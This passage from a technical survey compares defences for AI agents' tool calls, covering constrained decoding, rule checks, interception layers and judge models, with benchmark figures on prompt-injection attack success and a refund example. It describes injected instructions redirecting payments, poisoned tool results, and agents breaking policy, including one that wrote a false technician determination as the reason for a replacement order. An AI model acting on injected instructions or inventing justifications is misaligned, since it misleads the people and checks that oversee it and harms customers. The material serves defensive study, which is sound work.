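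Choosing each position separately could produce an invalid mixture, such as "Al-ob" from the permitted recipients "Al-ice" and "B-ob". CoDA prevents this by storing complete values in a trie and allowing only combinations that form one of them. If CoDA corrects the tool's name, the draft may still contain arguments for the old tool, so it turns that part back into noise and has the model generate it again.

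The main test used AgentDojo and DiffusionGemma, an open-weight diffusion model. The attacks were adaptive, with up to 100 attempts per case. On the Slack tasks, they succeeded against the undefended agent 95.2% of the time, compared with 5.3% for AgentDojo's fixed attack texts.

CoDA ran with two kinds of policy, model-written and hand-revised. Three language models each wrote a policy from the user's request, the tool descriptions and the definitions of the available constraints. For the hand-revised policy, people corrected a model's draft over several rounds, partly in response to test runs, so it represents a best case. Neither kind of policy was written using the attacks. Each cell in the table gives the attack success rate followed by task success under attack, and a range covers the results for the three models' policies.

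| Tasks | No defence | Hand-revised, every step | Model-written, every step | Hand-revised, last step only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | 95.2% / 62.9% | 0% / 66.7% | 0% / 48.1–51.9% | 1.6% / 35.5% |
| Workspace | 28.6% / 50.0% | 0% / 51.7% | 0% / 45.8–54.2% | 0% / 42.9% |
| Travel | 74.1% / 25.2% | 0% / 68.8% | 0% / 60.0–65.7% | 0% / 60.0% |
| Banking | 77.8% / 54.2% | 0% / 44.4% | 9.0–12.5% / 50.7–54.9% | 0% / 0% |

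No attack succeeded under the hand-revised policies. The policies' effect on task success is easier to see with the fixed attack texts, which rarely disrupted the undefended agent. Task success fell from 65.7% to 57.3% on Slack, from 59.8% to 55.9% on Workspace and from 57.9% to 44.6% on Banking, but rose from 67.9% to 74.7% on Travel.

About one attack in ten succeeded on Banking under the model-written policies. A likely reason is that CoDA leaves a payment's recipient unrestricted when it cannot find a permitted one. It looks in the user's request and, for a named recipient, can also consult earlier account records, but a request to pay a bill stored in a file may contain no account number. On Workspace and Travel, CoDA withholds the tool until it has a permitted value. A refund tool should also be blocked when the shop's records do not supply a destination.

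A simpler defence, a guardrail that prompts a Qwen3 model, did better than the model-written policies on Banking, letting through 6.3% of attacks with task success of 56.3%. It was less reliable than CoDA on Slack, where 4.8% of attacks succeeded.

Applying the hand-revised policy only at the last step was nearly as secure as applying it throughout, but the agent completed far fewer tasks. An early correction lets the model adapt the rest of the call, while a late one can leave a permitted destination inside a call that no longer makes sense. The comparison probably makes later checks look worse than they are, because the last-step version overwrites the finished text, whereas a normal rule check would return an error and let the agent try again.

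### Rules that depend on earlier calls

Some permissions depend on what the agent has already done. A shop might require the agent to identify the customer before it looks up an order. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues built Agent-C to enforce such rules (*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, 2025). A developer specifies the order of tool calls with conditions such as "before" and "after", and a rule can also use the results of earlier calls and the shop's records. For example, a rule can require that an earlier call identified a customer and that the order belongs to that customer.

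With an open-weight model, Agent-C works as follows:

1. The model writes the tool's name.
2. It writes one argument at a time. Agent-C checks each value's type, and if a number appears where the tool needs text, the model goes back and rewrites only that argument.
3. When the call has all its arguments, Agent-C fetches the relevant records.
4. An SMT solver tests whether the history, the new call and the rules can all be true together.
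5. If they can, the tool runs. Otherwise, the model goes back to the point before the tool's name and tries again. After a set number of failures, it receives an error message.

Agent-C checks types in a partial call, but runs the solver only on a complete call. The solver accepts a call if at least one continuation would satisfy every rule. For example, an "after" rule may require the agent to close a file after opening it. The solver accepts the call that opens the file because the agent can still close it later. If the agent ends the conversation with the file open, Agent-C can only report an error.

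In one of Kamath and colleagues' test cases, which is close to the kettle refund, a customer returns an order bought with a credit card, demands the refund through PayPal and threatens to complain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to make the PayPal refund, although its prompt contained a rule against it. With Agent-C, the model refused and passed the case to a person.

The formal rule behind that refusal is looser than the shop's policy. Both allow the original payment method, but the policy otherwise permits only an existing gift card on the customer's account, while the rule accepts any payment label that contains "gift_card". By itself, the rule would allow an attacker's gift card. τ-bench's own check on payment methods would catch this, but another shop's tool might have no such check.

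Kamath and colleagues compared Agent-C with two other guards on τ-bench, using the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 as the agent. AgentSpec enforces handwritten rules on proposed calls, and DynaGuard is a language model that checks calls against a written policy.

| Guard | Retail: rules followed | Retail: task success | Airline: rules followed | Airline: task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
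| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |

In this table, a task counts as a success only if the agent finishes the job and follows every rule. Part of Agent-C's advantage comes from this definition, because the unguarded retail agent could not have scored above 37.7% however well it served customers. AgentSpec did slightly better on the airline tasks.

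Kamath and colleagues also wrote 17 hostile tasks for each domain. In retail, the agent completed the harmful action in 13.7% of runs with no guard, 19.6% with DynaGuard, 2.0% with AgentSpec and none with Agent-C. With only 17 tasks, Agent-C's result is weak evidence that the rules have no gaps.

The providers of closed models don't expose the probabilities that Agent-C needs in order to go back to an earlier token. For these models, Agent-C checks each call once it is complete and prompts the model again if the call breaks a rule. The agents still followed the rules in every run, even without masking. Claude Sonnet 4.5's retail success rose from 76.5% to 80.5%, and its rate of harmful actions on the hostile tasks fell from 29.4% to zero. For GPT-5, retail success rose from 71.0% to 73.6%, and the rate of harmful actions fell from 3.9% to zero.

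A test with the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 isolates the benefit of going back within a call instead of rewriting the whole call. The model followed all the rules with both methods, but on retail tasks it succeeded 42.1% of the time when it could go back and 36.5% when it had to rewrite the call. Going back also cut the average output from 600 to 359 tokens per run. As with PCC-SQL and CoDA, intervening earlier mainly affects how much work the agent completes and how much computation it uses.

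Agent-C's guarantee holds only if no other process changes the records that the tools use, so Agent-C cannot by itself prevent two simultaneous refunds. The guarantee also depends on accurate records of what happened. Kamath and colleagues gave the agent an extra tool, `action_confirmed`, to enforce rules about the customer's consent. If the model calls that tool when the customer has not agreed, the solver will treat the consent as real. A shop should instead record consent from a button that the customer presses.

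### Masking tokens or explaining the error

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to apply formal rules about the order of calls and the values of arguments, which its system derives from a company's manual. In the paper's example, an agent that books business trips must check the distance first, and may book business class only if there is an urgent reason and no economy seat is available. Agents without a guard often invented an urgent reason.

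MENTOR uses these rules to determine which tools would be unsafe at each point and which would move the task closer to completion. It also blocks the agent from finishing while a required booking is still open. It then influences the agent in one of two ways.

The prompt variant lets the model write the call. If the call breaks a rule, MENTOR blocks it, quotes the rule and suggests a specific permitted call. For a blocked business-class booking, it would suggest the same flight in economy.

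MENTOR's token variant also changes the model's probabilities. It sets a token's probability to zero if the token can lead only to unsafe tools or completes an argument value known to be unsafe. It raises the probability of a token that continues a useful call from $p$ to $p + \eta b$, then renormalises. The constant $\eta$ was 0.5 in the tests, and $b$ grows each time the agent delays the useful call.

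MENTOR still checks the finished call in the token variant because it masks each argument separately, and two values can be acceptable individually but not together. In the shop example, order 1042 and the card used for order 1024 might both be permitted values, but a refund that combines them would send the money for the kettle to the wrong card.

The results below are from four sets of tasks in MANTRA, a benchmark that tests how well models follow manuals. They give the chance that all five runs of a task succeed. Llama 3.1 has 8 billion parameters and Qwen3.6 has 27 billion.

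| Tasks | Llama 3.1: prompt | Llama 3.1: token | Qwen3.6: prompt | Qwen3.6: token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 21% | 38% | 70% | 66% |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 9% | 42% | 65% | 58% |
| Retail | 18% | 30% | 39% | 18% |
| Airline | 36% | 57% | 64% | 55% |

Llama often repeated the blocked call despite the feedback, so changing its token probabilities helped. Qwen3.6 was able to act on an explanation and did better with the prompt variant. The standard errors are 4 to 8 points, so some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance. On another benchmark, AgentOrca, the prompt variant was better for all four open models tested, including Llama. On its banking tasks, Llama scored 0% without a guard, 43% with the token variant and 76% with the prompt variant. A team should therefore try clear error messages first, and consider masking if its model keeps repeating blocked calls.

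Anand and colleagues also found that the scoring program of a third benchmark, SOP-Bench, ignores the arguments of tool calls, which is a problem for anyone who uses it to judge argument filters. In 68% of the patient registration runs that the program counted as successful for an unguarded Qwen3 agent, the agent had registered a patient with values that did not match the earlier lookups.

MENTOR's rules are deterministic, but some of their inputs come from a separate language model, which reads the task and any free-text tool results and converts them into labels such as "no urgent reason". On the Sneaky Sasquatch tasks, replacing GPT-4.1 mini with Llama 3.1 as the labelling model cut a Qwen3 agent's chance of succeeding three times in a row from 70% to 2%. A poisoned tool result might also produce a false label, and MENTOR would then apply its rules as if the label were true. MENTOR does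 not handle tasks that involve a conversation with a person, so the shop could not use it for Dana's refund without changes.

### What has to hold for "0%" to be true

A result of 0% means that no call broke the policy as written in the software, which may not be the policy the shop intended. If the shop writes "any gift card" where it meant "a gift card on the customer's account", the decoder will enforce the wrong rule, and a test that uses the same rule will report no violations. The test should instead check what happened to the money, as AgentDojo's does when it inspects the final state.

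The policy also has to cover every field through which harm can occur. A mask on `find_orders` can keep another customer's address out of a query, but it has no effect on the body of `send_email` if the model already has the address from an earlier result. Similarly, if the constrained decoder refuses a request and the application passes it to an unrestricted model so that the customer gets an answer, the 0% no longer applies to the whole system.

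Finally, the figures for database queries are based on each query alone. An employee could ask for the total salary of a team, then for the total without one colleague, and subtract to find that colleague's salary. PCC-SQL would allow both queries because they use the salary column only inside `sum`. Only a limit that takes earlier queries into account could prevent the disclosure.

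## Checking the finished call against fixed rules

Once the model has finished writing a call, a filter can compare all the call's arguments with each other, with the shop's records and with earlier calls. The filter needs no access to the decoder, so it also works with a hosted model.

### The order of the tests

The order matters because later tests rely on values that the earlier steps have cleaned up.

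1. Parse the call strictly. Accept one object with exactly the expected arguments, and reject repeated arguments, unknown ones and leftover text.
2. Reduce each value to one standard form, such as a whole number of cents for an amount.
3. Test types and ranges.
4. Test values against allow-lists.
5. Test the call against stored state, such as who owns the order and how much the shop has already refunded.
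6. Test it against earlier calls, including any that haven't finished.
7. Allow the call, hold it for a person or refuse it. If no rule covers the call, or a test can't run, refuse it.

Strict parsing prevents two programs from reading the same text differently. For example, if a call contains two amounts, the checker might keep the first while the payment software keeps the last.

A program must convert a value to its standard form before testing it. MITRE's *CWE-180*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes a program that accepts any file path beginning with a permitted folder. Such a path can still lead back out of the folder, so the program should work out the final location first and test that. It should also decode encoded text only once, before the test, because a second decoding could produce an untested value. CMU SEI's *IDS01-J*, a coding rule for Java,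 similarly warns against testing text before normalising it. The mistake is still common. GCVE's *CWE-180*, a page in a vulnerability database, lists 74 cases, including a sign-in library that in July 2026 was still validating email addresses before normalising their characters.

The tool must also use the standard form. The simplest way to ensure this is to pass the cleaned-up values to the tool and discard the model's original text.

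Earlier calls matter because calls that are harmless on their own can do damage together, such as looking up a customer's address and then emailing it to an outsider. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) tested rules for single calls and for combinations of calls on 20 scenarios. The full set classified every scenario correctly, but accuracy fell substantially without the rules on combinations and on whether a tool's effects matched its declared behaviour.

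*MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) ends its ordered list of rules with one that refuses everything the others did not match, to cover cases nobody foresaw. The wording of a rule also affects what happens when a necessary fact is missing. In *NOMOS*, a rule of the form "block if the recipient is unknown" then lets the call through, whereas "block until the customer has confirmed" stops it. The *NOMOS* compiler therefore prefers the second form for rules about consent and authority.

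### A check for `issue_refund`

In the check below, `refuse` and `hold` end the procedure immediately, and `log` is the application's own record of calls and confirmations.

```
check_issue_refund(raw_call, session):
  # An error on any line ends in refuse("could not check this refund")

  call  = parse_strict(raw_call)      # exactly order, amount, destination
  order = four_digits(call.order)     # "1042"
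  cents = to_cents(call.amount)       # 60.00 becomes 6000

  if cents <= 0:
    refuse("invalid amount")
  if call.destination != "card_on_order":
    refuse("refunds go to the card used for the order")

  lock the refund record for this order:
    rec = db.find(order, customer = session.customer)
    if rec is missing:
      refuse("no such order on this account")
    if log.unfinished_refund(order):
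      hold("an earlier refund is still in progress")
    if cents != rec.paid - rec.refunded:
      refuse("amount differs from the amount owed")
    if not log.confirmed(order, cents):
      refuse("ask the customer to confirm the refund")
    if cents > 50000 and not log.staff_approved(order, cents):
      hold("a member of staff will review this refund")
    log.reserve(order, cents)         # also uses up the confirmation

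  allow(order, cents, rec.card)
```

Here are three calls from Dana's conversation. The first is the normal kettle refund. The second has the wrong order number. The third repeats the kettle refund after the payment system has sent the money but before it has reported back.

| Test | €60 for order 1042 | €35 for order 1043 | €60 for order 1042 again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form, range, destination | pass | pass | pass |
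| Order belongs to Dana | pass | fail | pass |
| No unfinished refund | pass | not reached | fail |
| Amount owed, confirmation | pass | not reached | not reached |
| Decision | allow | refuse | hold |

The check caught the third call because it counted the reservation from the first. The database still showed €60 owing, so checking the stored balance alone would have missed the call. If staff later approve a held refund, the application should run the whole check again, since the order may have changed while they were deciding.

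### Where to intercept the call

Aegis, a general design by Yuan and colleagues, modifies the software library that an application uses to access the model. When a response contains a tool call, Aegis pauses the application and sends the call to a separate server. The server extracts the text from all the arguments, including nested ones, compares it with 22 patterns typical of attacks and applies the operator's policies. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a reviewer, who has five minutes to decide. Aegis signs each decision and links it to the previous one so that an auditor can detect later changes to the log.

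Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in Yuan and colleagues' own test set, though all of them used known techniques, and it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. A refund call for order 1043 contains no suspicious text, and Aegis's policies are JSON Schemas, which can't look up who owns an order. The shop would have to add that check itself.

Aegis also doesn't check calls made outside the modified library. An operator can stop these calls from issuing refunds by giving the payment credentials only to the service that runs the check.

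### Turning a written policy into rules

A shop may already have its refund rules in a staff manual. *NOMOS* converts such a document into rule checks in four passes:

1. Ordinary code splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model matches each clause to a condition from a fixed list, such as "the user has not confirmed", and to the tools that the rule should guard. It does this five times, and only results that a majority of the attempts agree on survive.
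3. Ordinary code tests whether each rule can work, and repairs or rejects those that can't.
4. The compiler writes out the remaining rules, each with the sentence it came from.

The third pass catches serious faults. The model turned a clause about identifying the customer first into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer had been identified, including the two lookup tools needed to identify them. Other rules required confirmation before a simple lookup, or tested an argument that the tool doesn't have. In an experiment without the third pass, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work.

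A rule can function and still be wrong, so *NOMOS* also replays its rules over recorded conversations and counts the calls they would have refused in successful runs. In a telecom test, the policy required a bill to be overdue before the agent requested payment. The compiled rule instead forbade requests for overdue bills. The replay exposed the error because the rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs.

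AgentDojo has no written policies, so *NOMOS* adds a one-page policy for each of AgentDojo's four settings. The agent was the same gemma-4-26B model as in the earlier comparison of prompt defences. Task success here is measured without an attack.

| Tasks | Attack success: no defence | Attack success: NOMOS | Task success: no defence | Task success: NOMOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
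| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Workspace | 7.3% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| Slack | 70.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |

The banking rules lowered task success by 8.3 percentage points. The test had only 16 tasks, and the 95% interval runs from a loss of 20.8 points to a gain of 2.1, so the drop could be due to chance. AgentDojo's tool filter lowered success by more than twice as much on the same tasks.

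The difference between banking and Slack comes from one rule, which limits the agent to targets the user has named. The banking version also accepts recipients from the account's transaction history, and most legitimate payments go to a recipient the user named or one in that history. However, it refused to pay a genuine bill whose account number appeared only in the bill. On Slack, ordinary tasks often involve a channel or link that the agent finds by reading, and the rule treats these the same as an attacker's. A refund agent should be closer to the banking case, because the destination comes from the shop's records.

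Users still lost money in some banking attacks, despite the 0% attack success rate. In 8 of 288 attack runs, the agent made a payment that the injection had ordered but sent it to someone already in the transaction history. The benchmark did not count these runs as successes because the attacker received nothing. A stricter rule would allow a payment only if the user had requested that particular payment.

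### Five kinds of forbidden call

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, sort forbidden calls into five kinds, each of which needs a different test.

| Kind | Example | What the test uses |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid invocation | unknown tool or missing argument | the schema |
| State incompatibility | cancelling a flight that has departed | current records |
| Temporal incompatibility | cancelling a flight before looking up its details | earlier calls |
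| Authorisation failure | changing another customer's order, or acting without confirmation | ownership and consent |
| Policy prohibition | cancelling a non-refundable ticket | a ban that the customer's approval cannot lift |

LeanGuard's policies are programs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Each policy contains permits $P$, requirements $R$ and prohibitions $F$. For a call in context $c$, which includes the shop's records and the call history, the decision is

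$$\text{allow} \iff \bigvee_{p \in P} p(c) \;\land\; \bigwedge_{r \in R} r(c) \;\land\; \bigwedge_{f \in F} \neg f(c) \;\land\; \text{ErrorFree}(c).$$

A call passes only if at least one permit applies, every requirement holds, no prohibition applies, and every test runs without an error. Without the last condition, a program might treat a missing refund status for order 1042 as "not refunded" and pay the refund again.

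Sankar and colleagues proved that LeanGuard's code follows this formula for every possible history. The proof doesn't show that the policy is right or that the records are accurate.

In tests on τ²-bench with five Qwen models of 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, LeanGuard stopped 1,702 calls over two sets of runs. Authorisation failures were the most common kind, with 572 calls, of which 338 lacked the customer's confirmation. One call can have several kinds of failure. Another 72 stops came from faults in the software that connects LeanGuard to the benchmark, which is a drawback of refusing on every error.

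LeanGuard let no forbidden call through, as its design guarantees. Without it, at least 33 forbidden calls took effect, far fewer than LeanGuard stopped. Many of the stopped calls would probably have failed or changed nothing anyway. Task success was 72.7% without LeanGuard and 70.9% with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

On DTap, a prompt-injection benchmark, LeanGuard reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9% and of indirect attacks from 22.3% to 3.8%. Much of this reduction came from a policy that blocked all changes to data, and success on harmless tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. The telecom tasks are more informative because they rarely require such changes. On those tasks, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%, while success on harmless tasks stayed at about 75%.

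### When blocking a call raises task success

A filter can help an agent finish its task by blocking a call that would have ruined the task. Reddy, Challaram and Basu studied this in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) on τ²-bench's airline tasks, where the tools carry out many calls that the policy forbids. In 78% of the failures they observed, the database ended up wrong but no tool had reported an error, so the agent had no sign of the mistake.

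Four added rule checks, called gates, covered cancellations, baggage, the number of passengers, and changes to records that the agent had not read. With the gates, GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same gain. The chance that all five runs of a task succeed rose from 8% to 26%. GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but that test was not repeated, and the interval for the gain extends almost to zero.

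Most of the benefit came from the cancellation gate, which blocked 161 calls, all correctly. It was especially useful in a task where the customer lies about the booking, because it checked the database rather than the customer's claims. The baggage gate blocked 42 calls, 40 of them wrongly. In a test of five candidate gates, removing the cancellation gate lowered success, while removing any of the others raised it. Developers should therefore measure each rule's false blocks separately, since a good overall result can hide a bad rule.

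The gates did not help on retail tasks, where the tools already enforce many of the rules. Success fell from 62.5% to 57.8%. The drop may be due to chance, but a mistake in one gate also blocked corrected calls that the tool would have accepted. In *NOMOS*, the rules similarly raised airline success, from 39.2% to 47.6%, but made no clear difference in retail. They still reduced the share of data-changing calls that broke the policy, from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% in retail.

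Reddy and colleagues let a call proceed if a gate crashes, to avoid adding false blocks. That is reasonable in a benchmark, but a refund agent should refuse the call or pass the case to staff, because a delayed refund is easier to correct than money sent to the wrong person.

### Rules that miss the effect of a call

A rule that checks only the name of a tool or command can miss what its arguments do. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) tested the rules that eight coding agents use to decide whether a command may run without the user's approval. The 55 test commands had harmless-sounding names, but their arguments changed files or started other programs. Each agent approved between 9 and 47 of the commands.

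Other failures occurred because the checker interpreted the command differently from the shell, the program that runs it. Parsing alone doesn't solve this. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), the coding agent OpenCode parses each command and identifies the files its arguments refer to, yet it was among the eight agents that failed Li's tests.

Li's remedy, ShellPlan, reads the command once, checks the arguments against a list of permitted uses and runs exactly the plan it has checked, without a shell. It admitted none of 4,174 attack cases. Across ten models, agents completed 74 of 100 harmless tasks with ShellPlan and 93 without it. Smaller models accounted for most of the drop, and six frontier models completed all 36 standard development tasks.

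The same mistake can make a rule too strict. *NOMOS* compiled the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" into a block on the tool that updates flights. But the policy allows customers to change cabins, which they do with the same tool, so the rule blocked legitimate upgrades. A shop with a single `update_order` tool for addresses, items and payment details would need a separate rule for each kind of change.

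A rule can fail to apply because it names an argument the tool doesn't have. In an early version of the AgentDojo rules, *NOMOS* attached a test of the argument `recipient` to an email tool whose argument is called `recipients`. The test had no value to check, so it let every email through. Such faults allowed attacks to succeed in 14.3% of Slack cases and 7.3% of workspace cases until the compiler began to compare argument names with the schemas. Developers can catch these faults by testing each rule with a call it should refuse.

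Allow-lists with wildcards need similar tests. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the pattern `*.example.com` covers subdomains but not `example.com` itself, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). The agent checks deny rules first, then rules that ask the user, then allow rules, and it matches deny rules more loosely than allow rules. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) lists a similar asymmetry as one of three options, in which commands are read strictly when deciding whether to approve them and permissively when deciding whether to refuse them. It rates this option as safe but notes that users get more approval requests for odd but harmless commands. It also suggests testing many slight variations of each approved command to confirm that none runs without an approval request.

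An allow-list based on stored data is only as reliable as that data. The banking rule in *NOMOS* accepts anyone in the transaction history, so its reliability depends on who can add entries there. The shop should allow refunds to a saved gift card only if the customer added the card through a verified process, and perhaps only if they added it before the day of the refund.

Attacks can also do harm through the agent's reply rather than a tool call. In DTap's customer-service and travel tasks, such attacks still succeeded in 30.2% of runs with LeanGuard, compared with 41.0% without it.

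### Changes between the check and the execution

A call that passes every check can stop being allowed a moment later if the records change. A related problem arises when an agent reads a record in one call and relies on it in the next, by which time it may have changed. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, found that 56 of 66 AgentDojo tasks with at least two calls were vulnerable to this. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reviews later work that found the problem in ten open-source browser agents, where a web page can change after the agent has decided what to click.

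Lilienthal and Hong combined vulnerable pairs of calls into single tools, which removed the model's reasoning step between the calls and cut the average gap between them from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds. Together with rewritten prompts and automatic monitoring, this change lowered the share of vulnerable runs only from 12% to 8%. The monitoring detected just 14% of the vulnerable sequences that the agent planned.

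A rule check shortens the gap too, because it reads the records again just before the call runs. But by itself it can't stop two simultaneous refunds. LeanGuard has three remedies, which the shop can adopt:

- It gives each snapshot of the records a revision code and ties the customer's confirmation to it. If the order changes, the old confirmation no longer counts.
- It reserves the action before the tool runs. If the payment system doesn't answer, the reservation stays in place, and LeanGuard doesn't retry automatically.
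- It accepts each confirmation only once, for one exact set of arguments.

The second remedy works because the lock in the refund check above lets only one request at a time test for an unfinished refund and reserve a new one. All other software that issues refunds, including staff tools, has to use the same lock.

Single-use confirmation can annoy customers. In one *NOMOS* run, a booking failed because of a formatting error, and the rule blocked the agent's corrected attempt because the customer's "yes" covered only the first one. The agent then transferred the customer to a person, when it would have been better to ask for confirmation again.

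### What to tell the model after a refusal

A blocked agent has to find another way to help the customer, and an explanation of what went wrong helps it do so. Sankar and colleagues compared a bare refusal with one that named the broken rule and gave a hint, such as "ask the customer to confirm the exchange". With the explanation, blocked calls fell from 983 to 719, and the share of refused actions that agents went on to complete properly rose from 5.5% to 9.1%. Task success rose from 68.9% to 70.9%, which may be due to chance. Reddy and colleagues note that some of their own gain may come from the messages rather than the blocking.

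Most refused actions still didn't lead to a permitted one, often rightly, since some requests have no permitted version. An agent can also get stuck, as in one airline task where the same gate repeatedly blocked Reddy and colleagues' agent, which failed all five runs.

Software can sometimes work out how to correct a refused call. Sankar and colleagues replayed 252 refusals caused by argument values and used Lean to search for a similar call that the policy allows. It found one in 88 cases, and in 64 of these the correction was to send the refund to the original payment method. The agents never received these corrections, so the effect on task success is unknown. If a shop permits only one refund destination, removing that argument from the tool is easier.

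An explanation also gives information to an attacker. Chinaei (2026) points out in *Causality Laundering* that a refusal can reveal that a protected record exists, and that a series of refusals can let an attacker work out the rules. The shop should assume that whatever it tells the model can reach the customer. In the failed booking above, the agent told the customer about an "automated policy gate" and quoted the rule's internal code in its handover note.

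The shop can therefore log the exact rule, values and records behind each refusal, and send the model a fixed sentence about what it can do next. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) has a similar example, a suggestion that the agent should not email external addresses. "Refunds go to the card used for the order" is safe to reveal because it is probably already in the shop's terms. For order 1043, the message should be the same whether the order belongs to someone else or doesn't exist. The message for a large refund should mention a review by staff but not the €500 threshold, which a dishonest customer could use to decide how much to ask for. After a few refusals in one conversation, the application should pass the case to staff. This helps an honest customer who is stuck and stops a dishonest one from testing the rules one by one.

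## Checking the finished call with a classifier or a second model

The refund check can use the shop's records to determine who owns order 1042 and how much the shop still owes, but those records don't show whether an email to Dana also reveals something about a neighbour's order. A model-based check uses a trained classifier or a second language model, often called a judge, to answer questions like this.

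### Where fixed rules run out

Free text is the most obvious case, because a sentence such as "the customer at number 12 had the same problem with her kettle" contains no pattern to search for.

Rules are also poorly suited to checking whether an action matches the user's request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who told a coding agent to "cancel my job". The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The command was well formed and used valid credentials, but the user had never named that job, and it might have belonged to someone else.

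Sometimes the fact that makes a call illicit appears only in the conversation. In one TACT-Bench scenario, a customer says she can no longer open her email inbox, and the agent sends a password-reset link to it. A rule that compares the address with the shop's records approves the call because the address is on her account, but the policy requires a separate account-recovery process for customers who have lost access to their email. A developer could write a rule for lost inboxes, but only after thinking of the case, and some software would still have to recognise the customer's statement.

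### What the judge reads

A judge can receive the policy, the user's request, the conversation, earlier tool results and the proposed call. Most of these help it assess the call's purpose, but an attacker can influence several of them.

| Input | What it helps to establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages | what the user asked for | a dishonest customer can invent an approval |
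| Agent's messages | why the agent is making the call | the agent may give a false but convincing reason |
| Tool results | where a value came from | they can contain injected instructions |
| Proposed call | what is about to happen | a free-text argument can state something untrue |

The last row describes a real failure in TACT-Bench. A customer wanted a replacement sofa without the technician inspection that the policy requires. The agent ordered the replacement and wrote "technician total-loss determination" as the reason, although no technician had visited. A judge that accepted this argument as evidence would have approved the call.

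In Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic's classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. If a file contains an instruction to send the user's passwords to a web address, the instruction can't directly influence the classifier, which never reads the file. The classifier can still detect that the user didn't ask for the transfer. However, it can't determine whether the agent found a job number in a query result or made it up.

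Anthropic also tried giving the classifier other inputs. Adding the agent's messages and tool results made it worse at detecting actions that went beyond the request. When it saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

A shop can't copy this design unchanged, because its customers may be lying. It should label Dana's messages as claims and have its own code supply the facts the judge needs, such as the order's owner and the amount paid. It can then leave the delivery note and the agent's explanations out of the judge's input.

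### TS-Guard's three judgments

Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSafe*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model, TS-Guard, to check each tool call before it runs. TS-Guard reads the user's request, the earlier calls and results, the tool descriptions and the proposed call. It writes a short analysis, then answers three questions in order:

1. Is the user's request harmful?
2. Is the proposed call connected to an injected instruction?
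3. Is the call safe, controversial or unsafe?

If a poisoned delivery note redirects Dana's refund, the answers should be "no", "yes" and "unsafe". If Dana asks for the neighbours' orders, they should be "yes", "no" and "unsafe".

The training data consisted of 2,193 steps from agent runs, with labels for all three questions. For each step, the model generated 16 answers, and each answer earned a reward of

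$$r = 1 - \frac{\text{number of wrong judgments}}{3}.$$

Training then made answers with above-average rewards more likely. Rewarding all three judgments gave better results and fewer false alarms than rewarding only the final rating.

The table below covers 1,220 steps from AgentDojo, which was not in the training data. A rating of "controversial" counts as an alarm. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the published accuracy and detection figures.

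| Model | Unsafe calls detected | Safe calls flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, a content classifier | 21.9% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TS-Guard before training | 99.1% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 62% |
| ShieldAgent, an earlier agent guard | 97.2% | 54% |
| TS-Guard | 89.5% | 7% |

Several of the other models tended to flag harmless calls once an injection appeared in the history. TS-Guard was much better at identifying calls unrelated to the injection. However, it rated many unsafe calls "controversial", so detection would fall from 89.5% to 52.8% if an operator blocked only the calls rated "unsafe".

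Mou and colleagues also compared two responses to an alarm. LlamaFirewall, an existing guard system, stops the task, while their own method, TS-Flow, gives TS-Guard's analysis to the agent and lets it try again. Both used TS-Guard as the judge. Each table cell gives the attack success rate, then task success.

| Agent | Benchmark | No check | Stop the task | Give feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | AgentDojo | 56.2% / 26.9% | 1.0% / 20.8% | 1.2% / 42.8% |
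| GPT-4o | ASB, indirect injection | 80.0% / 48.0% | 5.5% / 46.6% | 6.2% / 49.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AgentDojo | 17.6% / 42.6% | 1.1% / 36.5% | 1.8% / 42.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | ASB, indirect injection | 86.5% / 52.3% | 6.5% / 50.0% | 7.0% / 58.1% |

Feedback was almost as secure as stopping, and the agents completed more of their users' tasks. LlamaFirewall also screens the input, though, so the response to an alarm isn't the only difference. When the feedback to the Qwen agent contained only the safety rating, 26.0% of the ASB attacks succeeded, compared with 7.0% when it contained the full analysis.

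On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful user requests, feedback raised the GPT-4o agent's refusal rate from 62.5% to 94.3%. All these agents use old models, and the attacks came from existing benchmarks. TS-Guard reads tool results, so an attacker who knew about it could write an injection that targets both TS-Guard and the agent.

### Rules and a judge against dishonest customers

TACT-Bench directly compares rule checks with a judge. Hashemi Rad and colleagues adapted one defence of each kind to its retail tasks. Both defences check every call that would change data and explain any refusal to the agent.

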